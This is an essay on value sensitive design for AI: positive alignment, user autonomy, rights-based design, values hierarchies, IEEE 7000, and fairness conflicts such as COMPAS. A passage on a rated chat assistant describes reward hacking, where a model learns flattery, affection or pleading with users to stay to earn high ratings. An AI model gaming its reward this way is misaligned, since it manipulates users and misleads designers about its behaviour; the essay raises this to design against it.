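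### What is analogy and what is evidence

Laukkonen and colleagues use a landscape to illustrate the difference between the two approaches. A model's behaviour moves across it during training and use, and tends to settle in certain basins, which mathematicians call attractors. Some basins represent bad behaviour, such as manipulation, bias and confident falsehood, and safety rules are the mountains that steer the model away from them. If there are only mountains, the model can end up anywhere on a wide plain where its behaviour is merely "not-unsafe". Positive alignment would add good basins, with different ones for different contexts and one for the goals people set themselves.

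This picture is useful, but nobody has mapped such a landscape for a real model. It depends on the assumption that the good basins lie well away from the bad ones, so that a model drawn towards the good basins will avoid the bad ones. This is the main thing a sceptic would want proved, since a system that tries hard to improve people's lives could end up quite close to manipulating them.

The comparison with psychology is better supported. Psychologists spent most of the twentieth century studying mental illness, then began to study what makes lives go well, and some found that this newer work also reduced psychiatric symptoms. But those findings are about people and may not apply to language models. Laukkonen and colleagues also compare an AI system to a doctor, who promotes health as well as treating disease, and whose judgment we trust while keeping the final choice. Patients can trust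 doctors partly because licensing boards and courts hold them accountable, so the comparison supports building institutions at least as much as it supports training models differently.

The paper's clearest results about models concern harm prevention. Early language models refused almost no harmful requests, and contemporary ones refuse more than 97%. Laukkonen and colleagues ran no experiment of their own on promoting flourishing. A fairly direct one would be to train two copies of a model, one on prohibitions only and the other on prohibitions plus measures of flourishing, and compare them on harms that neither was trained on. Following the users of both for a year would be better still. Until someone does this, the paper gives good reasons to research flourishing as a target but rather weak reasons to expect that research to make models safer.

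### Who decides what is good for the user

The oldest worry about projects of this kind is that an AI system that pursues its users' good may override what they want. Laukkonen and colleagues reply that the user should authorise the guidance. Someone who asks a model to keep them off gambling sites has consented to guidance, whereas a company that decides for them has imposed its own goals. People who only want a system that follows instructions should be able to have one.

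Jacobs offers a more detailed standard for when technology may steer people. It must not block or seriously burden their other options, they must know that it is influencing them and how, and the influence must serve both their interests and their own goals. Many users of a general-purpose model don't know what its developer trained it to encourage, so steering them would fail the awareness condition. And when someone's interests and goals diverge, as with a user who is determined to starve herself to get thin, Jacobs's standard permits no steering. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when a system may resist what a user wants for the sake of the user's long-term good, but don't answer the question.

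People also disagree about what a good life is. Philosophers have identified it with pleasure, getting what one wants, goods such as friendship and knowledge, and the exercise of virtue. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* sensibly replies that people have always lived well or badly without settling the theory, and that they widely agree on ingredients such as close relationships and meaningful work. Where people disagree, both this article and Laukkonen and colleagues would let communities adapt models to their own values.

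This moves the disagreement inside the community. In one of Laukkonen and colleagues' examples, a parent buys a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity. The parent has authorised the guidance, but the child receives it and may turn out to have a different view of a good life. Nussbaum's critics raise the same problem about her list of ten human capabilities, which they say should come out of democratic debate. She replies that the list is abstract and open to revision, so citizens can fill in the details. Jacobs adds that designers should revise it in light of what stakeholders tell them. This helps, but in the version Jacobs adopts, the theorist still has the final say over what the list contains.

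Laukkonen and colleagues concede a more practical objection, that harms are easier to agree on and measure than flourishing. The Gradient explains part of the reason. A company can count the minutes people spend on a site much more easily than it can measure whether their lives have more meaning, and any one app has only a small effect that is hard to separate from other influences. The Gradient expresses hope that language models will help, for instance by interviewing users about how a product affects them. For now, the difficulty is a good reason to keep binding limits tied to harms, because a regulator can enforce a ceiling on fake nudes but would struggle to enforce a minimum level of meaning in people's lives.

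The most worrying objection to making flourishing a design goal is that it lets companies justify steering their users. A firm that keeps its users talking because it profits from this could describe the result as companionship. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that any central attempt to define flourishing "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism", because knowledge of what makes a life good is local and scattered. They would separate the model from the values layered on top, so that charities, professions and online communities could each supply their own layer and users could switch between them.

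This is in tension with the technical half of their proposal. They want developers to add more examples of kindness and cross-cultural ethics to pre-training data, because much of a model's moral character forms during pre-training. But pre-training happens inside a few companies before any user or community has chosen anything. They hope for a variety of base models shaped by different influences, but the cost of building each one makes that harder. They also want models to remember a user's long-term goals and give these priority over impulses, as a good friend would. Unlike a friend, though, the model would keep that record for a company with something to sell.

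### Human rights as a different starting point

Some designers avoid the question of the good life by starting from human rights. In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) take their highest values from the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Dignity comes first, supported by freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life. Below these are more familiar aims such as privacy, transparency and safety, which stakeholders turn into requirements for a particular setting. They chose the Charter because it is the most widely shared and institutionalised statement of values among EU members, and they accept that other cultures may choose differently. They treat rights as moral values rather than case law, so a design may have to do more than the law currently requires.

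They explain dignity through three ways of violating it: humiliating people by making them helpless or taking away their say in how others see them, using them as interchangeable means, and treating their contribution as worthless. An algorithm that scores employees can do all three. If staff can't contest the score, they have to do what the algorithm scores highly, whatever they think good work is.

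Rights have two advantages over flourishing as a basis for limits. Governments have already agreed on a public text that sets them out, so a company can't redefine them. Rights also protect each person separately. If a designer added up wellbeing scores, the amusement of ten thousand users of an image generator might outweigh the misery of one person whose photograph they used, and respecting each person's dignity rules that out. Aizenberg and van den Hoven also accept that nobody should use AI in a setting where no design can respect the rights at stake.

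Rights give designers less guidance when a willing adult slowly harms only himself. A man who spends his evenings with a companion chatbot and loses touch with his friends may not have had any rights violated, but the concept of flourishing lets a designer say that something has gone wrong. The two approaches are compatible. Solidarity already involves more than leaving each other alone, and Aizenberg and van den Hoven say that designing for people's positive needs is central to their method. Case and VanderWeele, in *Grandeur of Humanity in the Age of AI*, describe a papal encyclical that judges AI by dignity and solidarity and also warns that relying on it too much can weaken creativity, judgment and relationships. Designers could reasonably use rights to set the limits that nobody may trade away, and flourishing to choose among the designs that respect those limits.

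### When limits protect people's abilities

Limiting an AI system is often compatible with helping people flourish, even though a limit removes an option, and Sen's approach shows why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on one common definition, human capabilities include bad ones, such as being able to kill or to pollute. The image generator lets its user humiliate a classmate and takes away some of the classmate's control over her own image. Removing the user's ability to humiliate her takes nothing worth protecting from the user.

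Limits that protect users from their own habits are harder to judge. VanderWeele and Teubner argue that AI's benefits are mostly instrumental, such as faster code or a better travel plan, while many of its threats are to things that make up a good life, such as reasoning, creating and loving other people. We lose these if we hand them over to a machine. VanderWeele and Teubner suggest, for example, that an employer might require staff to show they can do a task themselves before using AI for it, so that they can still tell when the output is wrong.

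That rule is sensible for a trainee analyst because it protects their ability to write reports. But an analyst with severe dyslexia may never write a fluent report unaided, so for them the same rule withholds something closer to an assistive device and takes away their ability to produce reports. The rule affects the two analysts differently because of their conversion factors, the circumstances that determine what each person can do with a given resource. The employer could fix this by asking staff to show that they can check a report, which is the skill it actually needs.

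VanderWeele and Teubner's proposal to discontinue most or all relational chatbots has the same problem on a larger scale. They cite a survey in which 52% of American teenagers were regular users of AI companions, and argue that these products take time away from real relationships and give people false expectations of them. They may well be right about many teenagers. But they also call for studies of whether the products affect loneliness in the long run, so they recommend a ban before they have the evidence that would justify it. (VanderWeele declares consulting fees from a company called Gloo, and Teubner co-founded a data company, though neither fact tells us much about the argument.)

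Whether a ban on companion chatbots would protect someone depends on what alternatives they have. A fifteen-year-old with classmates nearby has other ways to find company, and a limit may push him towards them. A housebound widow may have no other way, in which case a ban would only take something away from her. The same issue is more serious with therapy chatbots. Jacobs cites World Health Organization figures from 2001 showing that over half the world's countries had only one psychiatrist per 100,000 people. When a model refuses to discuss medication, a patient without a good doctor may lose the only advice available, while other patients lose only a convenience.

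It often makes sense to limit how people use an AI system in a particular setting without changing the model's abilities. VanderWeele and Teubner propose milder measures, such as a reminder after a certain time that the user might prefer to do something else. Aizenberg and van den Hoven describe a university that wants software to advise students on their courses. Part of an adviser's job is to produce a plan that fits the student's grades and specialism, which software can do well. The adviser also gets to know the student, suggests subjects they hadn't considered and calms them down before exams. The university could let the software draft the plan and still give each student an hour with the adviser. The student would lose nothing, provided the university didn't cut that hour to save money.

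## How a value becomes a design requirement

A university can timetable an hour with an adviser, but not the respect for students' dignity that is the reason for keeping the hour. An engineer whose brief contains only a word like "dignity" or "wellbeing" has to guess what to build, and another engineer would probably guess differently. Value sensitive designers can't remove the guesswork, but they have developed ways to record it so that others can see it and object.

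### The three investigations

Value-sensitive designers carry out three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigations, they work out who the stakeholders are, which values the technology affects and what those values mean. In empirical investigations, they find out what stakeholders need, think and experience, using methods such as interviews, surveys and observation. In technical investigations, they examine how existing technology supports or undermines those values, and they build and test designs that might support them better.

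Aizenberg and van den Hoven emphasise that the investigations can overlap or happen in any order, because the results of one often send designers back to another. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) gives an example from the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum. Designers have to protect privacy in a hospital's record system, so they let each member of staff see only certain fields. A critic then objects that privacy means control over information about oneself, and that by default only the patient should have access. This conceptual objection changes the technical design. The designers might interview patients and learn that patients want ambulance crews to see their allergies without asking. They might then test a prototype with an emergency override and find that tired staff use the override all day, which would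 raise a new question about what the patients had agreed to.

For technology that doesn't exist yet, designers can write value scenarios, which are detailed stories about people living with it. These help reveal misuse and slow effects that might otherwise go unnoticed. According to *About VSD*, the method's own website, designers also distinguish their own values from those of stakeholders and from those that the technology explicitly supports. The three can differ, as when a company cares about growth, its users care about privacy and its product explicitly supports only convenience.

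### The values hierarchy

A team can finish all three investigations with much material about values but no specification. In 2013 Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, proposed the values hierarchy to help with this. It is a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom.

One of his examples is housing for hens, where the value is animal welfare. Two of the norms are that hens should have enough living space and laying nests. "Enough living space" becomes at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area. An inspector can check those numbers with a tape measure. They also make the design easier to criticise, since 450 square centimetres is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper.

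*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) divides the move down the diagram into two activities. Conceptualising a value means clarifying what it is, largely independently of the setting. Specifying it means working out what it requires in a particular setting. Privacy, for example, has at least three conceptions. It can mean that other people don't know something about you, that you control who knows it, or that information goes only where the norms of the situation allow, so that your doctor hears things your employer doesn't. Each conception leads to different requirements for a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app needs an interface where users can choose who sees what and change their minds later. If it means following the norms of the situation, the designers must first establish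 which flows of data people find appropriate, then build those rules into the app.

The Delft Design for Values Institute article argues that a diagram with only three levels hides the choice of conception, and proposes a fourth level to show it. The example of hens suggests that this is a good idea. Animal behaviour scientists have understood welfare as meeting the needs hens would have in natural conditions, which is a reason to provide nests. If welfare is about how hens feel, designers might measure their stress instead, and could end up with different norms.

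Designers can also read the diagram upwards by asking what each requirement is for. Van de Poel calls this the "for the sake of" relation. Aizenberg and van den Hoven illustrate the hierarchy with privacy, which stakeholders in their example interpret as informed consent, confidentiality and the right to have one's data erased. Informed consent becomes a requirement that users actively opt in, and confidentiality becomes homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

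A lower element can serve a higher one in four ways:

- It can be a means, as an opt-in box is a means to informed consent.
- It can be a goal that contributes to a larger one, as confidentiality contributes to privacy.
- It can enable something without directly contributing to it. A clear explanation of how a company uses data makes informed consent possible, but a user who has read it hasn't yet consented to anything.
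- It can remove an obstacle, as a designer does by getting rid of a box that was already ticked.

These distinctions stop teams from claiming too much. For example, a company that has published a clear explanation has made consent possible but still has to obtain it.

Reading upwards also works on existing systems. Van de Poel points out that someone can start from the requirements and reconstruct values that nobody had stated. Outsiders could do this with an AI company that publishes its rules without the reasons for them.

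### Why the steps are not deductions

The figure of 450 square centimetres does not follow from the idea of animal welfare by logic alone. Each step down the hierarchy adds facts about the setting and a judgment about how much is enough. Someone can therefore accept the value but reject the norm, or accept the norm but reject the number, without contradicting themselves. The same is true of privacy, where a right to erasure may be vital on a social network but irrelevant for a camera that stores nothing.

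This means the diagram can't prove that a design is ethical, but it also makes the diagram useful in an argument. Van de Poel suggested in the Delft lecture that people who draw different hierarchies can compare them to find out where they disagree. A farmer and an animal welfare campaigner might both want "enough living space" and differ only about how many centimetres that requires. Or they might mean different things by welfare, in which case changing the size of the cage won't settle their disagreement.

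If requirements don't follow logically from a value, designers need another way to judge a specification. A reasonable test is whether meeting all the requirements would count, in that setting, as respecting the value. Designers can apply it by looking for a system that would meet every requirement and still fail to respect the value. For example, a cage could have all the required floor space and height but no nest, which is why the hierarchy also needs the norm about nests. Designers should also look for good designs that would fail a requirement, because that requirement is probably stricter than the reason behind it justifies.

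The hierarchy doesn't address whether something should be designed at all, a question that matters a great deal for AI. When someone at the lecture asked whether a designer who cares about animals should be designing a battery cage, van de Poel agreed that the question was morally important but said his approach didn't cover it. Similarly, a team could write careful requirements for how a model discusses virology without ever asking whether the model should have that skill.

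### An assistant that doesn't make people dependent

Suppose a company wants a chat assistant that doesn't manipulate its users or make them emotionally dependent on it. Developers have faced small versions of this problem for years. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) compares how two voice assistants responded in 2017 to a user who said "I am so sad". Amazon's Alexa in the United States answered "I wish I had arms to cuddle you", while the assistant from the Russian company Yandex answered "No one said life is a fun event". The first reply favours closeness and the second toughness, and Spiekermann and Winkler ask whether the developers had consciously thought about either value.

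The team first has to define the values at stake, autonomy and wellbeing. Autonomy could mean that people make their own decisions for reasons they understand, and that nobody influences them in ways they would object to if they noticed. Wellbeing is harder to define because relying on something isn't bad in itself, as with the housebound widow who has no other company. So the team might call a user emotionally dependent when she turns to the assistant for comfort so often that her relationships or daily life suffer, and she finds it hard to stop even when she wants to. By this definition, the widow's conversations are a problem only if they are making her life worse.

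For norms, the team could borrow from IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on digital farming. One of its norms for autonomy is to refrain from manipulating or steering users' decisions, and its requirements include always showing the available options with their pros and cons. That suits a farmer choosing a fertiliser. A chat assistant also needs norms about the relationship itself, so the team might settle on these four:

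- The assistant doesn't influence people through false claims, guilt or flattery.
- It shows people the real alternatives when they have a choice to make.
- It doesn't present itself as a replacement for other people.
- People can leave whenever they like, without pressure to stay.

Alexa's reply would fail the first of these because it expressed a wish to cuddle that the device did not have. The table gives invented examples of requirements that could follow from the norms. A real team would need more requirements than these.

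| Where it acts | Requirement | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers remove example conversations in which the assistant sounds hurt when the user leaves | Removes an obstacle to leaving freely |
| Training data | Human raters mark down praise that nothing in the conversation supports | A means to avoiding flattery |
| Behaviour | When a user says goodbye, the assistant gives one short reply and asks no new question | A means to leaving freely |
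| Behaviour | When a user asks what to choose, the assistant describes at least one serious alternative and its main advantage | A means to showing real alternatives |
| Behaviour | When a user says they have stopped seeing friends, the assistant takes this up and encourages contact | A means to not replacing other people |
| Interface | The app sends no messages in the assistant's voice asking the user to come back | Removes an obstacle to leaving freely |
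| Interface | Users can see how long they have spent with the assistant and set a limit | Enables people to leave when they want to |
| Company incentives | No manager's bonus depends on minutes of use or daily visits | Removes an obstacle to all four norms |
| Company incentives | A named person outside the sales and growth teams can delay a release that fails a requirement | Enables the company to enforce all four norms |

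The other rows probably won't last without the rows about incentives, though these may look out of place in an engineering document. A manager whose bonus depends on daily visits will eventually find a reason to make an exception for a friendly reminder.

An assistant could satisfy every row of the table and still make people dependent, simply by being patient, pleasant and available at four in the morning. Most of the rows limit what the assistant does to keep people using it, and some people will keep using it anyway. The company could add a daily time limit for everyone, but that would cut off the widow too. So the specification is incomplete, and the team can find out how incomplete only by following users for months, which brings its own measurement problems.

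A single requirement that at least 90% of users rate their conversations four or five stars would be a poor replacement for the table if the purpose is to protect wellbeing and autonomy. It is specific and easy to check, but a user who depends on the assistant will probably give it five stars. Her husband might give it one, but only users can submit ratings. Users also rate a conversation straight after it ends, whereas dependence develops over months.

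Machine learning makes this specification worse, because the developers may train the model on the same ratings. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* describes "reward-hacking", in which an AI system finds an ingenious way to achieve its objective that differs from what its designers intended. A model rewarded for high ratings may learn that affection and flattery are the easiest way to get them. The requirement would then produce the behaviour the team set out to prevent. Ratings are still worth collecting, since a sudden fall would be a sign of a problem, but high ratings don't show that users are free or doing well.

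### What machine learning breaks

In older software, engineers wrote the rules they wanted a program to follow into its code, where colleagues could read them. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, use an imaginary tax office to show why this no longer works. The office wants a neural network to pick out tax returns for closer inspection without bias. The designers leave ethnicity out of the data, then leave out postcodes too when they notice that these can stand in for ethnicity. They also check that the training examples are representative and that the network isn't copying the prejudices of the civil servants whose past decisions it learns from.

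Even after all this, the network may act as though it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote. Umbrello and van de Poel call such a bias emergent, because it arises from the learning, and opaque, because people may not find it by inspecting the network. They think the office could still address the problem, for instance by training the network to select cases fairly as well as to catch fraud. But the designers can meet every requirement about the inputs and still not get the output they wanted. Removing guilt-inducing conversations from the chat assistant's training examples, for example, doesn't guarantee that it will never induce guilt, because it may have learned the technique from novels.

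Systems can also change after release. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel argues that AI systems are more prone to unintended consequences than traditional technology, and harder to control, because they learn and evolve. A system that keeps learning may even "disembody" a value, meaning it stops serving one its designers had successfully built in. Today's chat models mostly don't learn from each conversation, since their weights stay fixed between versions. But an assistant can still stop meeting a requirement it once met, because developers often release new versions, they add features such as memory or a more human voice, and users find purposes that nobody planned for.

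Distinguishing between intended, embodied and realised values helps to locate what has gone wrong. Intended values are those the designers were aiming for. A system embodies a value if they designed it for that value and it serves the value when people use it properly. Realised values are those that actually come about when people use the system. The designers of a badly made pacemaker intended it to help patients, but it doesn't embody that value because it doesn't work. A well-made car embodies safety even if a driver crashes it.

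Each kind of gap needs a different fix. Suppose that some users become dependent on an assistant. If the assistant is well designed and the dependence arises because a school gives it to lonely pupils in place of a counsellor, the first thing to change is how the school uses it. If training rewarded affection despite the designers' intentions, the assistant doesn't embody the values they intended, and they have to redesign it. If they never considered dependence, they must start by adding its avoidance to the values they design for. Once designers know that their product regularly causes a harm, they can no longer call that harm unintended.

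Van de Poel recommends testing whether a prototype realises its intended values when people use it properly, and how well it still does so when they don't. This test is clear enough for a pacemaker, but much less so for a general-purpose model, which has no single proper use.

### An amended process, and a pandemic app

Umbrello and van de Poel adapt value sensitive design to these problems in a process with four phases, which designers repeat as often as they need to. They illustrate it with Corona Datenspende ("corona data donation"), an app that Germany's disease control agency, the Robert Koch Institute, launched in April 2020. People with smartwatches could volunteer data such as their heart rate, sleep and activity, along with their postcode. The software looked for signs of infection and mapped them by area. (Umbrello and van de Poel call it a contact-tracing app, but as they describe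 it, it mapped likely infections and did not record who had met whom. Some of the risks they discuss apply mainly to true tracing apps.)

The designers first analyse the context. For the app, this was a health emergency in which the government wanted both to slow the virus and to let people return to work and travel.

They then identify values from three sources. Some are values that the design should promote, which Umbrello and van de Poel take from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, in this case the goal of good health. Others are values that any AI system should respect, which come from a European Union expert group: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (people can understand how the system works, and someone is accountable for it). The last source is the context, including what stakeholders say. The German government promised that the app would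 be voluntary, but scholars warned that employers or public transport companies might require it, and that people might then switch off their phones to hide their contacts. In the Netherlands, sixty scientists and other experts warned their government that a tracing app could stigmatise people and give users a false sense of security, so that they kept less distance and spread the virus faster.

In the third phase, designers turn these values into requirements. Values to promote usually become criteria that the design should meet as far as possible. Values to respect become limits that every acceptable design must stay within. As norms between the two levels, Umbrello and van de Poel use seven existing principles for "AI for social good":

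- make testable claims about the system and introduce it in small steps
- guard against people gaming the inputs
- fit interventions to the users and leave them options
- explain the system in terms its audience can understand
- protect privacy and obtain consent
- treat people fairly in the situation at hand
- don't let automation narrow or distort how people make sense of things

For the app, the value of preventing harm is turned into design requirements through the principles of privacy and fairness. Technical measures for privacy include using pseudonyms, storing data on the phone, and deleting it automatically after a set period.

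The fourth phase is prototyping, which continues for as long as the system is in use. Technical tests can't show whether people will have a false sense of safety, so Umbrello and van de Poel recommend trials that start very small and grow, much as trials of new medicines do. If a trial reveals a value nobody had considered, the designers repeat the design cycle. In the emergency, the institute released the app directly, which Umbrello and van de Poel think may have been unwise.

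They applied their process only after the app was released, and critics had already publicly raised most of the concerns they list. The case therefore shows how designers could organise such concerns, but not that the process would have uncovered them or led to a better app.

The distinction between promoting a value and respecting it is probably the most useful one for limiting AI. A company could treat "helps users do well" as a goal to promote as far as possible and "doesn't use guilt to keep them talking" as a fixed limit to respect. Its engineers then couldn't justify a little manipulation by pointing to a large gain in helpfulness.

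### The IEEE 7000 standard

Companies that would rather follow a set procedure than a philosophical method can use IEEE 7000. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that publishes technical standards, approved it in June 2021. Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann (2025) call it the first technical standard to build ethical schools of thought into risk-based design. According to Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022), 154 experts took part at some point over five years, and the working group replied to more than a thousand comments. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted the text in 2022.

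The standard has four main processes and a fifth that keeps the work transparent throughout. The team first describes how the system will operate and in what setting. It then elicits values from stakeholders, ranks them, turns them into requirements, and designs the system to address the risks to those requirements. A "Value Lead", who should know both ethics and engineering, guides the team but isn't solely responsible for ethics.

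To elicit values, the team and a broad group of stakeholders answer three questions drawn from moral philosophy: what good and bad effects the system would have if many people used it (utilitarianism), how it would affect people's character in the long run (virtue ethics), and which principles it would affect, among those they hold and want society to keep (duty ethics). The question about character suits the chat assistant well, since dependence partly concerns how years of use change a person. If the local culture has another ethical tradition, the standard encourages adding a question based on it.

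Spiekermann and Winkler think teams should not begin with a ready-made list of values, and they give a small example. Students in Vienna studied a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. One group read a list of values that included privacy and picked out privacy as the main issue. Another group skipped the list and talked to customers in the shop, who cared most about getting help quickly and minded sharing their location less if they got help in return. Umbrello and van de Poel do want a list for AI, because stakeholders may not think of its typical problems. Both worries seem justified, so it would make sense to talk to people first and check the list afterwards. IEEE 7000 comes close to this. After the interviews, the team uses the law and the philosophical literature to describe each value more fully, and it considers existing ethical guidelines when ranking the values,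 which could put privacy back above helpfulness in the shop.

The next steps resemble van de Poel's hierarchy, but the levels have different names. A core value, such as privacy, has several value qualities, such as informed consent. The team writes an "ethical value requirement" for each pair of value and quality. In Spiekermann and Winkler's example, the requirement is that users can easily consent to the use of their data, with information that is instantly accessible and understandable to laypeople. Some requirements are purely organisational. If the fashion shop's app has a button for summoning help, the shop has to employ enough staff to respond.

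For each technical requirement, the team identifies threats that could prevent the system from meeting it, and the engineers design a control for each threat. In riskier projects, they also estimate how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do, and they document the risk that remains. The team records all of this in a value register, where a chain of numbers links each control to the value it protects.

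For the chat assistant, one chain might start with wellbeing as core value 2 and freedom to leave as quality 2.1. Requirement 2.1.1 is that a user can end any conversation in one step, without pressure to stay. One threat is that training on user ratings teaches the model to plead with users to stay. The control is to remove pleading from the training examples and check every new version for it. If a later version still pleads, someone can trace the numbers back to the value and look up why the team thought the control was enough.

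Most of the evidence about the standard comes from people who helped make it or who sell services based on it. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group and wrote the first draft. She and Winkler report three case studies in which each stakeholder identified an average of 16 to 19 values. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 54 ways the platform might violate values and 63 values it might promote. The technology chief of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, said the approach changed 80–85% of how one designs a system and that he would "definitely use it again". IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* is an interview with the consultancy msg Plaut, which ran workshops on a business system with an AI assistant for Austria's largest private education provider. The consultancy says the workshops uncovered risks early and built trust with the works council.

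These accounts make it plausible that the method helps teams notice more harms. Spiekermann and Winkler say that it detects ten times as many harms to values as ordinary development does. But a team that notices a harm still has to prevent it, and none of these cases includes a comparison of finished products to show whether those built with the standard did less damage.

The cases also show how much depends on management. One telemedicine company used the method after it had fixed its business purpose, and its managers were reluctant to change course. Spiekermann and Winkler list conditions that an organisation must meet, including enough time for the work and a commitment to ethics from its leaders. The introduction to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of the standard, describes these conditions only as making the voluntary standard easier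 to apply.

Companies that build products on someone else's AI model face a further difficulty. Spiekermann and Winkler say the standard requires partners who are willing to give access to their systems, and they concede that such partners are often hard to find. A start-up that rents a model from a large AI company can write a good register for its own interface and still be unable to see what the model learned.

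### Checking the links by computer

Some researchers have tried to make the links between values and requirements precise enough for a computer to handle. In *Let it RAIN for Social Good*, Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum (2022) express these links in formal logic as statements that X counts as Y in context Z. For instance, ticking an empty box might count as consent on an online form. An earlier approach, Glass-Box, used such statements to derive requirements that software can monitor. But experts had to repeat the work for every application, and the approach covered only what software can measure.

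Brännström and colleagues store norms in a reusable network. Each norm links a value, a stakeholder and a system feature that threatens that value for that stakeholder. For example, one norm links data governance, the end user and the handling of personal data. Someone assessing a product records which features it has, and the network returns the norms that apply. Software can check some of the requirements, and people answer questions about the rest. In each category the product gets the score of its worst violation, so a company can't make up for a serious failure by doing well on something minor.

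This should save a lot of work and make assessments more consistent. It can't show that the links are right, because a person had to judge each one before it went into the network. If someone enters "five stars counts as wellbeing", the computer will check for five stars even if they are a poor measure of wellbeing.

In June 2026, Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues made a broader criticism in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*. They accept that value sensitive design is good at eliciting values, but argue that it lacks concrete mechanisms for turning them into system properties, so the values remain largely qualitative. They add that it gives designers little help after release, when people's values may change. This is too sweeping as a description of the whole field. Their paper doesn't discuss the values hierarchy or IEEE 7000, and a value register already provides much of the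 traceability they call for. Umbrello and van de Poel had also extended the method to a system's whole life five years earlier.

The criticism is fairer about the last step, turning a norm into a number or a specific behaviour. A team can use the hierarchy to record "450 square centimetres" and argue about it, but the hierarchy includes no method for choosing 450 over 600. The chat assistant's designers have the same problem when deciding how many hours of use a week are too many. Herrmann and colleagues want designers to judge systems by how values show up in behaviour, using measurements together with surveys and interviews of the people affected. They leave testing this on real systems to future work. For the assistant, designers would go back to users and their families some months after release and change the requirements if the answers were bad.

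## How engineers and social scientists settle conflicts between values

Choosing a number gets harder when it affects two values at once, as with the chat assistant's daily time limit, which would protect some users but cut off the housebound widow. Designers face a value conflict when different values favour different designs and no single value always takes priority. (If safety always took priority, they could just build the safest design.)

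Seat belts are a simple case of conflict between safety and freedom. Drivers can ignore an ordinary belt. A car that won't start until the driver buckles up is safer but leaves no choice, and a car that beeps at unbelted drivers falls somewhere in between. Engineers can estimate how many lives each design would save, but they have no engineering method for deciding how many lives a driver's freedom is worth.

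### What each discipline contributes

Social scientists can study whom a technology affects, what people mean by contested words such as "fair" or "safe", and how institutions react to something new. Engineers know what they can build, measure and guarantee. Teams often need both kinds of knowledge to answer a single question.

Some American courts use software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date if released before trial. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe how such a tool might come with a guarantee that racial disparities in treatment will stay below a stated percentage if the court uses certain cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. But the tool only makes recommendations, and judges don't follow them consistently. If a judge overrides it more often for one group, the guarantee may be worthless.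 Engineers can't discover this from the tool's inputs and outputs, so someone has to study what judges do before the engineers can work out what they can still promise. Selbst and colleagues therefore advise engineers to include at least one social element, such as the judge's decisions, in the system they analyse.

Social scientists can also find out that people use the same word to mean different things. *Beyond Safety*, by Fiannaca, Bennett and colleagues, accessibility researchers at Google, gives an example. Blind Americans from minority backgrounds didn't want image-description software to guess strangers' gender, because it might guess wrongly. Blind women in India wanted it to guess, because they worried about their physical safety when asking for help, and because approaching unknown men could be taboo. Both groups could reasonably say they wanted the software to be safe, and testing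 its accuracy would not have revealed that they disagreed.

Reactions inside an organisation are just as hard to predict from a specification. Selbst and colleagues recount a study of two otherwise identical hospitals that introduced CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians, who were already struggling over authority, began to fight over who could run the machine and interpret its results. If an AI company adds a safety filter, its sales and safety teams might similarly fight over who may grant exemptions.

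Working together is difficult partly because people don't notice that they disagree. Bos de Vos (2020), in *A framework for designing for divergent values*, writes that teams rarely discuss values explicitly, or discuss them too abstractly or too specifically, so members may wrongly think they mean the same thing. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, give the example of a data scientist and a caseworker at a public employment service who understand different parts of the same system. The two can't cooperate without simplifications, such as a short explanation of how the model reaches its recommendations. But whoever simplifies also decides what to leave out, which De Troya and colleagues regard as a political choice. They call a simplification that omits something important a "misabstraction", and they trace several cases in the tender for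 a public employment service's recommendation software.

Engineers and social scientists working on a model that finds flaws in software could, for example, aim to help anyone responsible for a program repair it without giving strangers a working attack on it. Social scientists would find out who is responsible for programs in practice, including unpaid volunteers, while engineers would test how reliably the model can distinguish a repair from an attack.

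### The formalism trap

Engineers need definitions they can compute. This leads to what Selbst and colleagues call the formalism trap, which is treating a contested idea as settled because someone has written a formula for it.

Their best-known example is COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between racial groups. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the score was fair because it was equally accurate for each group. An invented example shows how both sides can be right about the numbers.

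| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool labels high risk | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk labels that prove correct | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Reoffenders the tool misses | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Non-reoffenders the tool wrongly labels high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but people who wouldn't reoffend are four times as likely to receive one in group A as in the other group. Better programming can't remove this conflict, because no tool can make its labels equally reliable and also equalise the rates of false positives and false negatives as long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect.

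So people have to choose a definition, and the right choice depends on the setting. When software screens job applications, Selbst and colleagues suggest that wrongly rejecting someone may matter most, because the rejected applicant never gets an interview, while a wrongly accepted one only takes up some of the employer's time. In criminal justice, wrongly labelling someone high risk may matter most because it can keep them locked up.

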